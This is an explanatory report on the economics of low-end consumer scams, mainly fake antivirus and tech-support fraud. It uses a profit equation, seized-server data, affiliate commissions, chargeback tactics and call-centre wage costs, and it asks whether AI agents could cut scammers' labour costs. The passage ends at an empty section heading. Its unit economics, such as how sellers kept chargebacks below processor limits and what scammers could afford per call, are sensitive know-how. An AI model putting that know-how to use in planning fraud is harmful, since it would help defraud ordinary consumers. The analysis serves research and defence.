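# Will AI agents change the economics of low-end consumer scams?

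## What is a low-end consumer scam, and how does it make money?

A low-end consumer scam is a fraud that takes anywhere from tens of dollars to a few thousand from each of many ordinary people, about whom the scammer knows little. Familiar examples are fake antivirus software, which reports invented infections and charges for removing them; tech-support fraud, in which a caller or pop-up window persuades someone that their computer needs a paid repair; and commodity ransomware, which locks the files on a single device and demands a fixed, fairly low ransom. These frauds are businesses with suppliers, staff and running costs. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Whether AI agents will change these frauds depends largely on which of their costs agents can lower.

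Investment fraud and attacks on companies take far more money from far fewer victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes cryptocurrency investment scams as long campaigns of psychological manipulation, run mostly by organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The bureau received 72,984 complaints of investment fraud of all kinds in 2025, with an average loss of about $118,500. The average was about $123,000 for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to make a firm wire money. A criminal who expects sums like these can spend weeks on one person, but that much work isn't worthwhile for $50 or $300.

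Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has worked out the theory behind this division. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people. A targeted attacker therefore has to find people worth much more than the average, which is possible only if their value is visible and concentrated among a few people. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) adds that criminals who prey on the mass of internet users need either scalable costs or an efficient way of finding viable targets. Many low-end scams combine scalable and targeted work. Showing a fake warning to a million people is scalable, but talking a worried person through a payment takes individual effort.

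### The scam funnel

A scam funnel is the series of stages from people reached, to people who respond, to people who pay, to money the criminal can spend. A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who go on to a later one. It means little unless both stages are named, because getting money from 5% of the people who respond is very different from getting money from 5% of the people reached.

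The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, described each step of a scam in its case against Restoro and Reimage, two companies in Cyprus. According to the FTC (2024), fake Microsoft Windows pop-ups warned people of viruses and urged them to scan their computers. The scan typically reported serious problems whatever the state of the computer, and the software to fix them cost $27 to $58. Buyers then got a number to call to "activate" the software. Telemarketers routinely told callers that the software was not enough and that they needed a technician, for another $199 to $499, according to an FTC (2024) notice to consumers. The companies settled for $26 million. Refunds came to 736,375 payments totalling more than $25.5 million, or about $35 each, according to the FTC's (2025) yearly report on older consumers.

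The scammer shares the proceeds of such a funnel with many others. Traffic sellers supply advertising space, web visitors or bulk messages, and usually charge by the view, click or message whether or not anyone falls for the scam. An affiliate, an independent criminal who finds victims for someone else's scam or malware, takes a share of the revenue instead, and so bears the risk that nobody pays. Call handlers earn wages whether or not their calls succeed.

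Scammers also face costs after the victim pays. A payment processor submits a merchant's card transactions to the card networks and pays the merchant the proceeds, less a fee. It also passes on chargebacks, which are card payments that the bank reverses after the customer disputes them. Restoro and Reimage charged American cards through Paddle, a British processor, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress; Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle the agency's allegations. If the money arrives another way, such as by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, a cut may go to launderers and to money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money.

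A scammer doesn't have to build any of this alone. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) describes the underground economy as a "loose federation of specialists" who sell dozens of separate components that criminals assemble into new schemes. *Plug and Prey*, a study of online anonymous markets, points out that this outsourcing lowers the barrier to entry. A beginner needs less money to start but owes suppliers more of the later takings.

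### The profit equation

These payments fit into one equation for the profit from a scam campaign:

**profit = N(q·s·R·k − m − q·h) − F**

The values in the right-hand column below are invented. They describe no real scam and serve only to show how the terms work together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | people reached | 1,000,000 |
| m | cost of reaching each person | $0.005 |
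| q | share of people reached who respond | 0.2% |
| h | handling cost: what the scammer spends on dealing with one person who has responded, whether or not that person pays | $4 |
| s | share of respondents who pay | 5% |
| R | price, averaged over everyone who pays | $300 |
| k | share of the price the scammer keeps after commissions, fees, refunds and laundering | 50% |
| F | fixed costs, such as software and servers | $1,000 |

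In this invented campaign, a million people see the lure, 2,000 respond and 100 pay a total of $30,000, of which the scammer keeps $15,000. Reaching the million people costs $5,000, handling the 2,000 responses costs $8,000 and fixed costs are $1,000, which leaves a profit of $1,000.

Dividing by the number of payers, N·q·s, gives the profit per payer before fixed costs: R·k − h/s − m/(q·s), or $150 − $80 − $50 = $20. The $80 is the cost of twenty conversations at $4 each, only one of which ends in a payment. The other nineteen are with false positives, people the scammer pursues who never pay. The scammer wants to find viable victims, people who would pay if pursued to the end, but can't identify them in advance.

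Handling respondents is therefore worthwhile only if s·R·k is greater than h, which means s must exceed h/(R·k). In the example, this threshold is 2.7%. If the handling cost fell from $4 to $1, the threshold would drop to 0.7%, and profit would rise from $1,000 to $7,000 with the same number of victims. Profit is also sensitive to k. With handling still at $4, a scammer who kept 40% of the price instead of 50% would lose $2,000.

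The equation treats its terms as independent, but they affect one another. A vaguer lure may bring in more respondents but a smaller share of payers. A higher price puts some people off and gives others more reason to dispute the charge, which lowers k. The cost of reaching people may rise with N as the scammer runs out of people who are cheap to reach. The terms also have to be interpreted differently for different scams. For Restoro, R would be an average across people who bought only the software and those who also paid for the technician. For ransomware, "responding" means the malware has locked the person's device, and h can be close to zero if the victim pays without exchanging messages.

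An AI agent affects h most directly, because it can take over conversations that now need a paid person. It could reduce m by writing the advertisements and messages, though the scammer would still have to pay for advertising space and phone lines. It could also reduce F by producing software and web pages that a scammer would otherwise buy. N could grow where a shortage of staff had limited it. The effect on q and s is harder to predict, because more fluent and personal approaches may persuade more people, but may also make the public more suspicious as they become more common. R could change if an agent tailored the price to each person. k seems least likely to change, since it depends on banks, card networks and the owners of accounts. Complaint data currently offer little help in measuring these effects, as only about 2% of the FBI's complaints for 2025 mention AI.

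### The present scale

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Investment fraud made up $8.6 billion of that, and tech and customer support fraud $2.1 billion. The FTC counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for the same year. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FBI's center contributes some of its data to the FTC's database.

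Most of this money did not come from low-end scams, even in categories whose names suggest it did. The average loss in the FBI's tech-support category was about $44,700 per complaint. The label covers everything from the purchase of a $40 program to the loss of a person's savings. The FTC describes an older adult who called the number on a pop-up in December 2024 and eventually wired $49,500, which the bank froze in time. Losses are even larger in gold courier scams, in which victims of tech-support or government impersonation hand over cash or precious metals. The FBI received roughly 725 such complaints in 2025, with losses totaling $311.8 million. That is about twelve times the total Restoro refunds, which went to about a thousand times as many people.

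Losses are also uneven in imposter scams, in which the scammer poses as a bank, a company or a government agency. Reported losses reached $3.5 billion in 2025, according to the FTC. Quartz reported that about four in five of the roughly one million complaints involved no loss, and that the median loss among people who did lose money was $700. The roughly 200,000 people who lost money therefore lost an average of about $17,500, or 25 times the median.

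Growth in total reported losses is also a poor guide to growth in low-end scams, which could double or halve without changing the total much. Between 2020 and 2024, the losses that people aged 60 and over reported to the FTC rose fourfold. The number who reported losing more than $100,000 rose by 351%, while the number who reported losing less than $10,000 rose by 39%.

Under-reporting probably hides small losses more than large ones. FTC surveys found that only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private complaints organisation). Another study matched customer records from nine FTC cases against complaints. It found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher. The FTC used these two rates to estimate true losses for 2024. None of the nine cases had an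 average loss of $10,000 or more, so the agency also made a very cautious estimate that assumed victims reported every loss of that size. The following figures break both estimates down by size of loss.

| Loss per person | Reported, 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
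| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | about $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The whole gap between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion comes from losses of $10,000 or more, which have little to do with low-end scams. Losses under $10,000 come to about $19.5 billion on either assumption. They are 7% of the reported money, but could be from a tenth to more than half of the true total. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) scaled up the FBI's figures to estimate losses of $148.2 billion for 2025. Its totals for cryptocurrency and for AI-related fraud are both about seven times the FBI's, as is its overall total, so it seems to apply one multiplier to losses of every size. Its estimate therefore adds no information about low-end losses in particular.

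Surveys can include scams that victims never reported. For *United States of Scams* (2026), which banks, telecom firms and Meta helped fund, Gallup asked 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025. About 6% said that a scammer had deceived them personally, which implies some 15 million victims nationwide. Across all the scams in the survey, the median loss was $500, the mean was $5,578, and half of the victims lost between $125 and $2,000. Gallup estimates that national losses totaled $68 billion, but the 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion because a few very large losses can greatly change the mean. The small losses are easier to estimate. If the middle half of victims lost between $125 and $2,000, then the three quarters who lost least lost between $2 billion and $10 billion in total.

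## How did fake antivirus businesses make their money?

Fake antivirus software was one of the most common internet frauds of the late 2000s. Its finances are unusually well documented because researchers and journalists obtained several sellers' internal records. These cover more than two million sales, mostly at $50 to $100 each, and provide real values for several terms of the profit equation.

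The scam usually began on a web page. Someone searching for news, such as a celebrity's death, would click on a result that criminals had pushed up the rankings and land on a page that pretended to scan the computer. The page reported infections and offered a program to remove them. Criminals also installed the program on other people's computers without their consent, either through a browser flaw or because the computer already belonged to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines on which the controller can install software.

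Once installed, the program showed constant warnings, and some versions also blocked files and websites. It looked like a free trial that could detect threats but not remove them. To remove them, the victim had to buy a licence by card on the seller's website. The buyer then received a key that switched off the warnings, so the purchase seemed to have worked. A generator technician in North Dakota believed he had bought a Symantec product until the journalist Brian Krebs contacted him, according to Krebs on Security (2010).

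Sellers used the software's warnings to persuade people to buy, so they spent almost nothing on each person who saw the warnings and didn't pay. Because this handling cost, h, was already close to zero, an AI agent would have saved them little before the sale.

### The records of three businesses

The fullest accounts come from *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011). The researchers used Anubis, a system that runs suspicious programs and logs what they do, and searched its logs for the signals that fake antivirus programs sent after each installation. Disposable front-end servers relayed these signals to hidden back-end servers. The researchers traced the traffic to the back-end servers and took their evidence to the hosting companies, which shut the servers down and gave the researchers access to the contents.

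This produced copies of 21 servers (17 front ends and four back ends) from three businesses that the paper calls AV1, AV2 and AV3. The databases recorded installations, sales, refunds and conversations with technical support. The last three rows of the table below are derived from the paper's counts.

| | AV1 | AV2 | AV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January–April 2010 (about 3 months) | January 2009–May 2010 (16 months) | March 2008–August 2010 (about 30 months) |
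| Installations | 8,403,008 | 6,624,508 | 91.3 million |
| Sales | 189,342 | 137,219 | 1,969,953 |
| Revenue | $11.3 million | $5.0 million | $116.9 million |
| Conversion rate from installation to sale | 2.25% | 2.07% | 2.16% |
| Revenue per installation | $1.35 | $0.76 | $1.28 |
| Revenue per sale | $60 | $37 | $59 |

The paper gives AV1's conversion rate as 2.4%, but its own counts make it 2.25%. With the corrected figure, all three businesses made one sale for every 44 to 48 installations. Their prices differed much more. AV1's cheapest licence cost $49.95, while AV3 charged at least $79.90, including a compulsory $19.95 support fee. Within this range, price doesn't seem to have much affected how many people paid, though the programs may also have differed in how aggressively they behaved.

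Large businesses differed from small ones in the number of computers they reached. AV1 and AV3 each recorded roughly three million installations a month and took in money at a rate of more than $45 million a year. AV2 recorded about 400,000 a month and took in less than $4 million a year.

The revenue figures are less reliable than the sales counts. For AV1, multiplying each licence's sales by its list price gives exactly the reported revenue of $11.3 million, so that figure must be before refunds. The same calculation gives $8.6 million for AV2 and $164 million for AV3, far above what the paper reports. Leaving out the support fee would bring AV3 down to about $125 million. Discounts, declined cards or refunds might explain the remaining differences, but this is a guess. The sample also isn't random, because it includes only businesses whose hosting companies were willing to help.

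### Visitors, installations and buyers

A conversion rate of about 2% from installation to sale leaves out everyone who saw a fake scan and closed the page. Cova, Leita and colleagues measured this earlier stage the year before in *An Analysis of Rogue AV Campaigns*. Some scam servers had a public status page that listed visitors' internet addresses and the pages they requested. For 44 days, the researchers continuously sampled the six servers that gave enough detail, and counted 372,096 distinct addresses interacting with fake antivirus sites.

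Of the addresses that requested a fake scan, 25,447 (7.7%) requested a download the same day and 306,248 did not. The conversion rate from scan to payment was 1.36%. The paper estimates that the six servers took in between $111,000 and $186,000 at $30 to $50 a sale, which implies about 3,700 buyers.

The 1.36% can't be compared directly with the 2% from the seized databases because the two rates have different denominators. Cova and colleagues divided by the number of people shown a fake scan in their browser, most of whom never installed anything, while Stone-Gross and colleagues divided by the number of computers already running the program. If 7.7% of people who saw a scan downloaded the program, and 2.2% of installations led to a sale, then only about 0.17% of those who saw a scan (one in 600) would have paid, an eighth of the rate that Cova and colleagues estimated.

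Part of the gap probably comes from how they measured payment. They could see requests for a payment page but not whether a card payment went through, and they call their own figure a best case. Their cautious alternative borrows a 0.26% conversion rate from a study of spam email and puts revenue at $21,000 to $35,000. The calculation from installations may instead understate the rate. Many installations in the seized databases may have come from botnets and browser flaws, and people who never chose the program may have been less willing to pay for it than people who downloaded it because they were frightened. Some sites also sold the licence directly, without a trial. The true rate from fake scan to payment therefore probably lies between 0.17% and 1.36%, which is a wide range for a scammer deciding how much to pay for a visitor.

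The installation figure has some support from elsewhere. The security firm Secureworks examined Bakasoftware, a Russian affiliate programme that supplied a product called Antivirus XP 2008. According to statistics posted by its administrator, one leading affiliate made 154,825 installations and 2,772 sales in ten days, a rate of 1.8%. But the administrator was using these statistics to recruit, and so had a reason to exaggerate. Similarly, a reader called Damon commented on Krebs on Security's *Fake Antivirus Industry Down, But Not Out* (2011) that scammers typically promised one sale in 50 in recruitment advertisements, and that the rate might differ when someone simply paid for installations in bulk.

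### Who shared the takings

Affiliates took the largest share of sales revenue. Stone-Gross and colleagues report commissions of 30% to 80% of sales, and Bakasoftware offered 58% to 90%, with higher rates for affiliates who sold more. Its top affiliate earned $146,525 in ten days, or $53 per sale and 95 cents per installation.

Other programmes paid for each infected computer, whether or not its owner bought anything. One recruiting site offered $6 to $180 per thousand computers, with higher rates for American machines, according to Fox News' *Special report inside a global cybercrime ring*. The top rate, 18 cents a computer, was far less than the $1.35 that AV1 took in per installation. An affiliate who accepted it gave up a large potential income for a guaranteed payment, and the seller took the risk that nobody would buy.

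Affiliates' earnings were very unequal. A hacker known as NeoN published the account balances of Bakasoftware's ten highest-earning affiliates after an acquaintance broke into its website and obtained the administrator's password. The balances ranged from $58,160 to $158,569 and totaled $894,000, which Secureworks believed was earned in a single week. Account numbers in the list ran past 5,000, so even if most accounts were inactive, a few affiliates were earning far more than the rest. The leading Bakasoftware affiliate made 277 sales a day, so eight affiliates of that size could have supplied all of AV1's sales, which averaged about 2,100 a day.

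One of the ten accounts had a conversion rate above 75% on some days, along with a very high refund rate. Secureworks suspected that its owner was buying the software with stolen card numbers, rather than tricking people into buying it, and laundering the stolen money through the commissions.

The rest of the income statement has to be approximate. Stone-Gross and colleagues put processors' fees at up to about 15% of sales and refunds at 3% to 8.5%. The statement below applies these rates to $100 of sales at three levels of commission and assumes $2 for chargebacks.

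| | Low commission | Middle | High commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Affiliates | −$30 | −$55 | −$80 |
| Payment processor | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Refunds | −$3 | −$6 | −$8.50 |
| Chargebacks (assumed) | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Left for everything else | $50 | $22 | −$5.50 |

At the high commission, the business would lose money before it had paid for any software or staff. An operator could afford that rate only if it went to a few affiliates or applied to what remained after fees, refunds and chargebacks. The second arrangement would leave the operator about $15 per sale. In the middle case, AV1 would have kept about $2.5 million of its $11.3 million, or $13 per sale. In the profit equation, k is then about 0.2, much lower than the 0.5 in the invented campaign, but m is zero because affiliates on commission pay the cost of reaching people.

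Servers and domain names accounted for very little of that $13. AV1 had 18 servers and 276 domain names. Cova and colleagues found that an ordinary server cost about $50 a month and a domain name $3 to $10 a year, so AV1's would have cost between $3,500 and $5,500 for three months, less than 0.1% of its revenue. Hosts that ignore complaints may charge more, but even at ten times the price, the total would be under 1% of revenue.

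The most important unknown is what the three businesses paid programmers and support workers. The seized data do not show this, what the businesses spent on shell companies and laundering, or how much the owners kept. Wages may have been a substantial cost, judging by Innovative Marketing, a company with offices in Kiev that pioneered this kind of software. Fox News reports that it had hundreds of employees on three floors, a human resources department, call centres and catered holiday parties.

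Innovative Marketing was probably larger than any of the three businesses in the study, though its revenue is uncertain too. A researcher at the security company McAfee estimated its 2008 revenue at $180 million by multiplying 4.5 million order numbers, issued over 11 months, by a typical price of $39.95 (Barrett, 2009, *FOCUS 09*). An order number doesn't prove that a payment went through, so the estimate could be much too high. The FTC accused the operation of deceiving over a million consumers, and a US court later imposed a judgment of more than $163 million in the case.

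### Processors that built the merchants

A fee of up to 15% is high for processing a card payment, but some processors also helped set up the fake antivirus businesses. ChronoPay was Russia's largest processor of online payments, and it also handled airline tickets and utility bills. In 2010 someone stole and leaked tens of thousands of its documents, which show that it created fake antivirus merchants itself, according to Krebs on Security (2011). ChronoPay's Spanish division founded one such merchant, Innovagest, and paid for its incorporation, domain name, hosting and toll-free support lines. ChronoPay employees created two more companies in Cyprus. The files include more than 75 pages of card payments to one of the websites involved, from Americans who paid $50 to $150 each.

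ChronoPay also seems to have run its own affiliate programme, Crusader. ChronoPay executives later set up the domains and payment systems for MacDefender, a similar scam aimed at Apple users (Krebs on Security, 2013).

Pavel Vrublevsky, ChronoPay's chief executive, told Krebs in 2009 that ChronoPay had no connection with Innovagest and that scammers were abusing its services. After the leak, he defended the arrangement as normal for "high-risk" merchants, those likely to attract many chargebacks or to vanish without warning. He said a processor in this market owns the companies that hold the merchant accounts and provides their customer support. He also said that some customers secretly let others use their accounts. In one case, hundreds of small merchants had shared a single account, and one of them was a well-known distributor of fake antivirus software.

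The internal emails that Krebs published don't fit the second explanation, under which ChronoPay was careless rather than complicit, though it may be true of some accounts. In June 2010, when a bank was asking ChronoPay for a list of the websites behind its software sales, one employee told a colleague that the company had one entirely legitimate software project and about a dozen merchants selling "black" software. The company was preparing two clean web shops as cover. The employee wrote that the sites that really sold the software lasted less than a couple of weeks, and that ChronoPay itself did not know their addresses.

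Innovative Marketing's history suggests why sellers would pay well for help processing payments. According to Marc D'Souza, one of its executives, a Bahraini bank dropped the company in 2005 because too many customers were disputing their payments. The company spent five months without a processor before a bank in Singapore took it on and put through tens of millions of dollars in backlogged payments. D'Souza gave this account in a lawsuit in which the founders accused him of embezzling millions, so he was not a neutral witness. Krebs on Security reported that many of the industry's largest programmes stopped in 2011, also citing difficulty processing cards.

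### Refunds as protection

A seller would lose its card account if too many buyers complained to their banks, but most buyers didn't complain to anyone. Krebs obtained the records for two batches of sales from April 2010. In one, 367 of more than 2,000 victims disputed the charge or asked for a refund, and in the other, 163 of 1,678 did. Some of the rest still believed they owned real antivirus software. Others were ashamed, including a social worker in Texas who knew he had been cheated and preferred to forget it.

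Stone-Gross and colleagues built an economic model of how a seller deals with the minority of buyers who complain. The seller can grant or refuse each refund request. Granting one costs the seller the price of the licence. If the seller refuses, some buyers give up, but others obtain a chargeback from their bank. The payment processor tolerates chargebacks up to a limit, beyond which the seller risks losing the account and all future sales. A profit-seeking seller will therefore refuse refunds while chargebacks are low and grant more of them as chargebacks approach the limit.

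A simplified version of the calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Let R be the price, c the chance that a refused buyer obtains a chargeback, p the chance that one more chargeback costs the seller its account, and V the future profit that would go with it. Ignoring chargeback fees, refusing a refund pays only if

**(1 − c)·R > c·p·V**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is $60, that 30% of refused buyers obtain a chargeback, and that the account is worth $1 million in future profit. Refusing a refund then earns the seller $42 on average, against an expected loss of $300,000 times p, the chance that a chargeback closes the account. Refusal stops paying once p exceeds 0.014%, or about one in 7,000. The seller can keep the money when chargebacks are far below the limit, because p is practically zero, but almost any refund is worth granting close to the limit.

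The model predicts that refunds will rise when chargebacks do, and the researchers tested this with a regression on the businesses' records. For AV1, 100 more chargebacks were associated with about 64 more refunds. The researchers suggest that processors and card companies could look for this pattern to identify fraudulent merchants.

The main weakness of that proposal is that the researchers had no comparable data from honest firms. Honest merchants also want to keep their card accounts, and their refunds and chargebacks would also rise together after a good month of sales or the release of a faulty product. The correlation alone can't show that a merchant is fraudulent, or even that it was reacting to the limit. Better evidence would be a sharp rise in the share of refund requests granted when chargebacks were just below the limit, followed by a fall once chargebacks had dropped, and a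 comparison with honest sellers of similar software.

Other evidence suggests that sellers managed complaints deliberately. None of the victims Krebs traced had been able to reverse the payment through their card company, but a few had the charge cancelled after ringing the seller's own support number. Krebs asked Visa why a new programme against merchants with many unhappy customers did not cover fake antivirus sellers. A Visa representative replied that the company was seeing far fewer chargebacks for them than for sellers of dietary supplements.

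Innovative Marketing invested heavily in call centres for the same purpose. Its software was supposed to report that the computer was healthy once the victim had paid. When it didn't, staff guided callers through the steps to make that message appear, which often meant disabling their genuine antivirus software. The McAfee researcher Dirk Kollberg spent hours listening to recordings of these calls, which the company had left on an exposed server. Barrett reports that 95% of the callers were happy by the end.

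## What does human labour cost in a tech-support scam?

Sellers of fake antivirus software needed few staff before a sale, because the program frightened people automatically. In a tech-support scam, the web page still reports an infection, but it shows a phone number instead of a download, and the worker who answers spends 15 minutes or more persuading the caller to pay for a repair. An AI agent might take over this work, and it could save at most what scammers now spend on that labour.

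According to *By Hook or by Crook* (Srinivasan, Alam and colleagues, 2017), the scam was almost a decade old by 2017 and began with cold calls. Later, scammers used web pages to get victims to call them, which saves labour. A cold caller has to talk to everyone who picks up, so wages are part of m, the cost of reaching each person. If the victim calls first, the scammer pays wages only for talking to people who have already responded, so wages become part of the handling cost, h.

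In a typical call, the worker asks for remote access to the computer, presents ordinary system messages as signs of infection and names a price. If the caller agrees, they pay for a fake repair. Calls are similar enough that *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) could extract their stages and scripts from recordings by scambaiters, who pose as victims to waste scammers' time.

### Sixty calls to scammers

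The best measurements of this labour come from Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016), in *Dial One for Scam*. They built ROBOVIC ("robotic victim"), a program that visits web pages automatically. Every day it opened 10,000 possible misspellings of popular web addresses and, later in the study, 3,000 links from services that show an advertisement before forwarding the visitor. Both kinds of address often lead to disreputable advertising networks, which send some visitors to scam pages. In 250 days from September 2015, ROBOVIC found 8,698 scam domains and 1,581 phone numbers.

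The researchers then talked to 60 scammers, posing as people who knew little about computers and letting the scammers connect to a disposable virtual machine. The scammers took 17 minutes on average to name a price. The 60 calls took more than 1,300 minutes altogether, or about 22 minutes each, even though the researchers usually hung up soon after hearing the price. In five transcribed calls, the scammer spoke 1,367 words on average and the supposed victim spoke 530.

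Most scammers offered two or three support packages, priced from $70 to $1,000. The average across all packages was $291, about five times what AV1 and AV3 took per sale of fake antivirus software. The $291 is an average asking price, as the researchers never paid. Real victims may have chosen cheaper packages, although the workers tended to steer callers towards the middle one. Call length and price were only weakly correlated (0.11).

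To estimate how many people staffed each of ten scam numbers, 20 volunteers called each number at once and stayed on the line for 90 seconds. On average, 11 volunteers reached a scammer, ranging from 5 to 19 across the numbers. The paper treats 11 as a lower bound, since other workers may have been busy with real victims. But it could be too high for a single call centre if a routing service split a number's calls among several.

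The researchers also obtained internet addresses for 41 of the 60 scammers. Thirty-five were in India, four in the United States and two in Costa Rica.

### The $9.7 million estimate

Miramirkhani and colleagues used public server status pages to count visitors, as Cova and colleagues had done for fake antivirus. They recorded 1,688,412 internet addresses across 142 domains in two months. They assumed that 2% of these belonged to people who paid, and multiplied that number by $290 to estimate takings of more than $9.7 million.

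The 2% is the share of fake antivirus installations that led to a sale, according to Stone-Gross and colleagues. Visitors to a scam page have installed nothing and still have to make a phone call, so a smaller share of them are likely to pay. The table below also applies 0.17% and 1.36%, the low and high estimates for people who saw a fake antivirus scan, and 0.26%, the rate for spam email.

| Conversion rate from visit to payment | Payers | Takings at $290 each | Share of visitors who must call, if one caller in ten pays |
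|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (original estimate) | 33,768 | $9.8 million | 20% |
| 1.36% | 22,962 | $6.7 million | 13.6% |
| 0.26% | 4,390 | $1.3 million | 2.6% |
| 0.17% | 2,870 | $0.8 million | 1.7% |

The last column is a check on whether each conversion rate is believable. If one caller in ten paid, a 2% conversion rate would mean that 20% of visitors called. Even if one caller in three paid, 6% of visitors would have had to call, which seems high for a page that most people were trying to close.

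The number of visitors is also doubtful. Singapore accounted for 22.4% of the addresses, or about 378,000, which is a lot for a country with fewer than six million people. Some of these visitors were probably automated, or repeat visitors with new addresses, but several people in a household or office can also share one address. Takings of around $1 million seem more likely than $10 million for these 142 domains, but every rate in the table comes from another kind of fraud.

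### Wages per call and per sale

The wage cost of a call depends on how long it lasts and how much of their paid time workers spend on the phone:

**wage cost per call = hourly wage × minutes per call ÷ (60 × share of paid time spent on calls)**

Miramirkhani and colleagues measured how long calls last but not wages, waiting time or the share of callers who paid, so those have to be assumed. Suppose that a call takes 22 minutes, that a sale adds another 40 minutes on the phone for the payment and the fake repair, and that workers are on the phone for half of their paid hours. Suppose also that wages, including any commission, are $3 an hour in India and $15 in the United States. A call that ends without a sale then costs $2.20 in India and $11 in the United States.

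Payment costs reduce what the scammer has left for wages. If processing fees, refunds and chargebacks took 23% of the $291 price, as in the middle case for fake antivirus, $224 would be left. The last two columns of the table show the most a scammer could pay for each incoming call without losing money, not counting rent and other overheads.

| Calls per sale | Wages per sale at $3 an hour | Wages per sale at $15 an hour | Highest affordable price per call, at $3 an hour | Highest affordable price per call, with free labour |
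|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $15 | $75 | $41.80 | $44.80 |
| 10 | $26 | $130 | $19.80 | $22.40 |
| 20 | $48 | $240 | $8.80 | $11.20 |
| 50 | $114 | $570 | $2.20 | $4.50 |

If a sale takes ten calls, wages are 9% of the price in India and 45% in the United States, which helps to explain why the researchers found most of the scammers in India. An Indian call centre with 11 staff on eight-hour shifts could handle about 100 calls a day and make ten sales, charging victims about $2,900 in total and paying $264 in wages.

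Half of that wage bill pays for time workers spend waiting for calls. A call centre needs enough staff for its busy hours and has to pay them through the quiet ones, while the operator of an AI agent would pay little when nobody was calling. If workers were on the phone for a quarter of their paid time instead of half, every wage figure in the table would double.

Scammers may spend more on incoming calls than on wages for the people who answer them. About 10% of the scam domains contained code from a commercial pay-per-call service, which charges advertisers for each call instead of each click. The researchers did not learn what scammers paid for these calls. At ten calls per sale, scammers would spend as much on calls as on wages if each call cost $2.60, and they could afford to pay up to $19.80 per call.

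If scammers compete for the same calls, the price of a call should rise towards the most they can afford, and the sellers of calls will take much of the profit. Free labour would then make little difference to a scam that already turns many of its calls into sales. At ten calls per sale, it would raise the most a scammer could pay for a call by 13%, from $19.80 to $22.40. At 50 calls per sale, that maximum would double. Cutting labour costs is therefore most valuable for reaching people who are unlikely to pay, whose calls a human call centre can barely afford to answer.

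### Phone numbers and blacklists

Scammers also have to keep their web pages and phone numbers working. Domains are cheap to replace. Miramirkhani and colleagues found that 43% of scam domains were reachable for no more than three days after the ROBOVIC crawler discovered them. By April and May 2016, the crawler was finding more than 1,000 domains a week. The supply of phone numbers grew much more slowly. Fifteen telecom providers supplied the 1,581 numbers, but four accounted for more than 90%. Pressure on a few companies could therefore have affected most of the scams that ROBOVIC found.

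Blacklists offered much less protection. After removing pages on shared hosting networks and merging subdomains, the researchers had 1,524 registered domains. Public blacklists together included only 108 (7%), and 16 of those were listed by the day ROBOVIC first found them. The other 92 were added an average of 38 days later, when many scammers would already have moved to a new domain. VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus engines, did better, with 64% of the domains flagged by at least one engine. But on average only about three of its 68 engines flagged each of these domains, so most antivirus users would have received no warning.

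Phone-number lists also missed most of the scammers' numbers. The best complaint website listed 19.9% of them, and all the websites and apps combined covered 27.4%. Each of the five phone apps tested recognised fewer than 1%, and some labelled scam numbers as legitimate computer businesses.

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for scams that reached people through search engines instead. They took common phrases from 500 known scam sites, turned them into 2,600 search queries and ran these every day on five search engines. They then used internet address records to find related domains on the same networks. The table compares their results with those from ROBOVIC.

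| | Miramirkhani and colleagues | Srinivasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the victim | Malicious advertising | Search results and search advertisements |
| Period | September 2015–May 2016 | April–August 2016 and January–March 2017 |
| Scam domains | 8,698 | 9,221 |
| Phone numbers | 1,581 | 3,365 |
| Numbers from the four largest providers | Over 90% | Under 40% |
| Registered domains flagged on VirusTotal | 64% | 10.8% |
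| Numbers on any list checked | 27.4% | 26.1% |

The two studies found few of the same domains, so neither came close to finding every scam. The difference in phone providers matters most for defence. Four companies supplied most of the phone numbers in scams spread through malicious advertising, but scammers who used search engines bought numbers from a much wider group. Controls at a few providers might therefore stop many of the advertising scams but have little effect on the search-engine ones.

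Alongside "aggressive" pages with alarms and pop-ups, the search study included many "passive" pages that resembled the website of an ordinary repair company. Passive pages had a median lifetime of about 100 days, compared with about nine days for aggressive ones. They are also aimed at people who are already looking for help, so more of their callers may be willing to pay, which would reduce the number of calls per sale.

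In the search results, 72% of advertisement links and 54% of ordinary links led to pages that the study classified as scams. These shares don't apply to all searches for technical help, because the queries came from the wording of scam sites and one of the search engines had links to browser hijacking. The researchers excluded well-known websites, kept pages with toll-free numbers and used a classifier trained to distinguish technical-support pages from other pages, so they may have counted some small, honest repair companies as scams. The count of aggressive pages is more reliable, since an honest company has no reason to trap visitors with alarms.

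*Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024) examined tech-support scams aimed at cryptocurrency users. It found that platforms had blocked 8.8% of the scammers' email and 35.3% of their online forms, and that Twitter had the most effective detection of the platforms studied. This is a different measure from the earlier blacklist tests, but here too most of the email and forms remained in use.

### Why the $291 price may no longer hold

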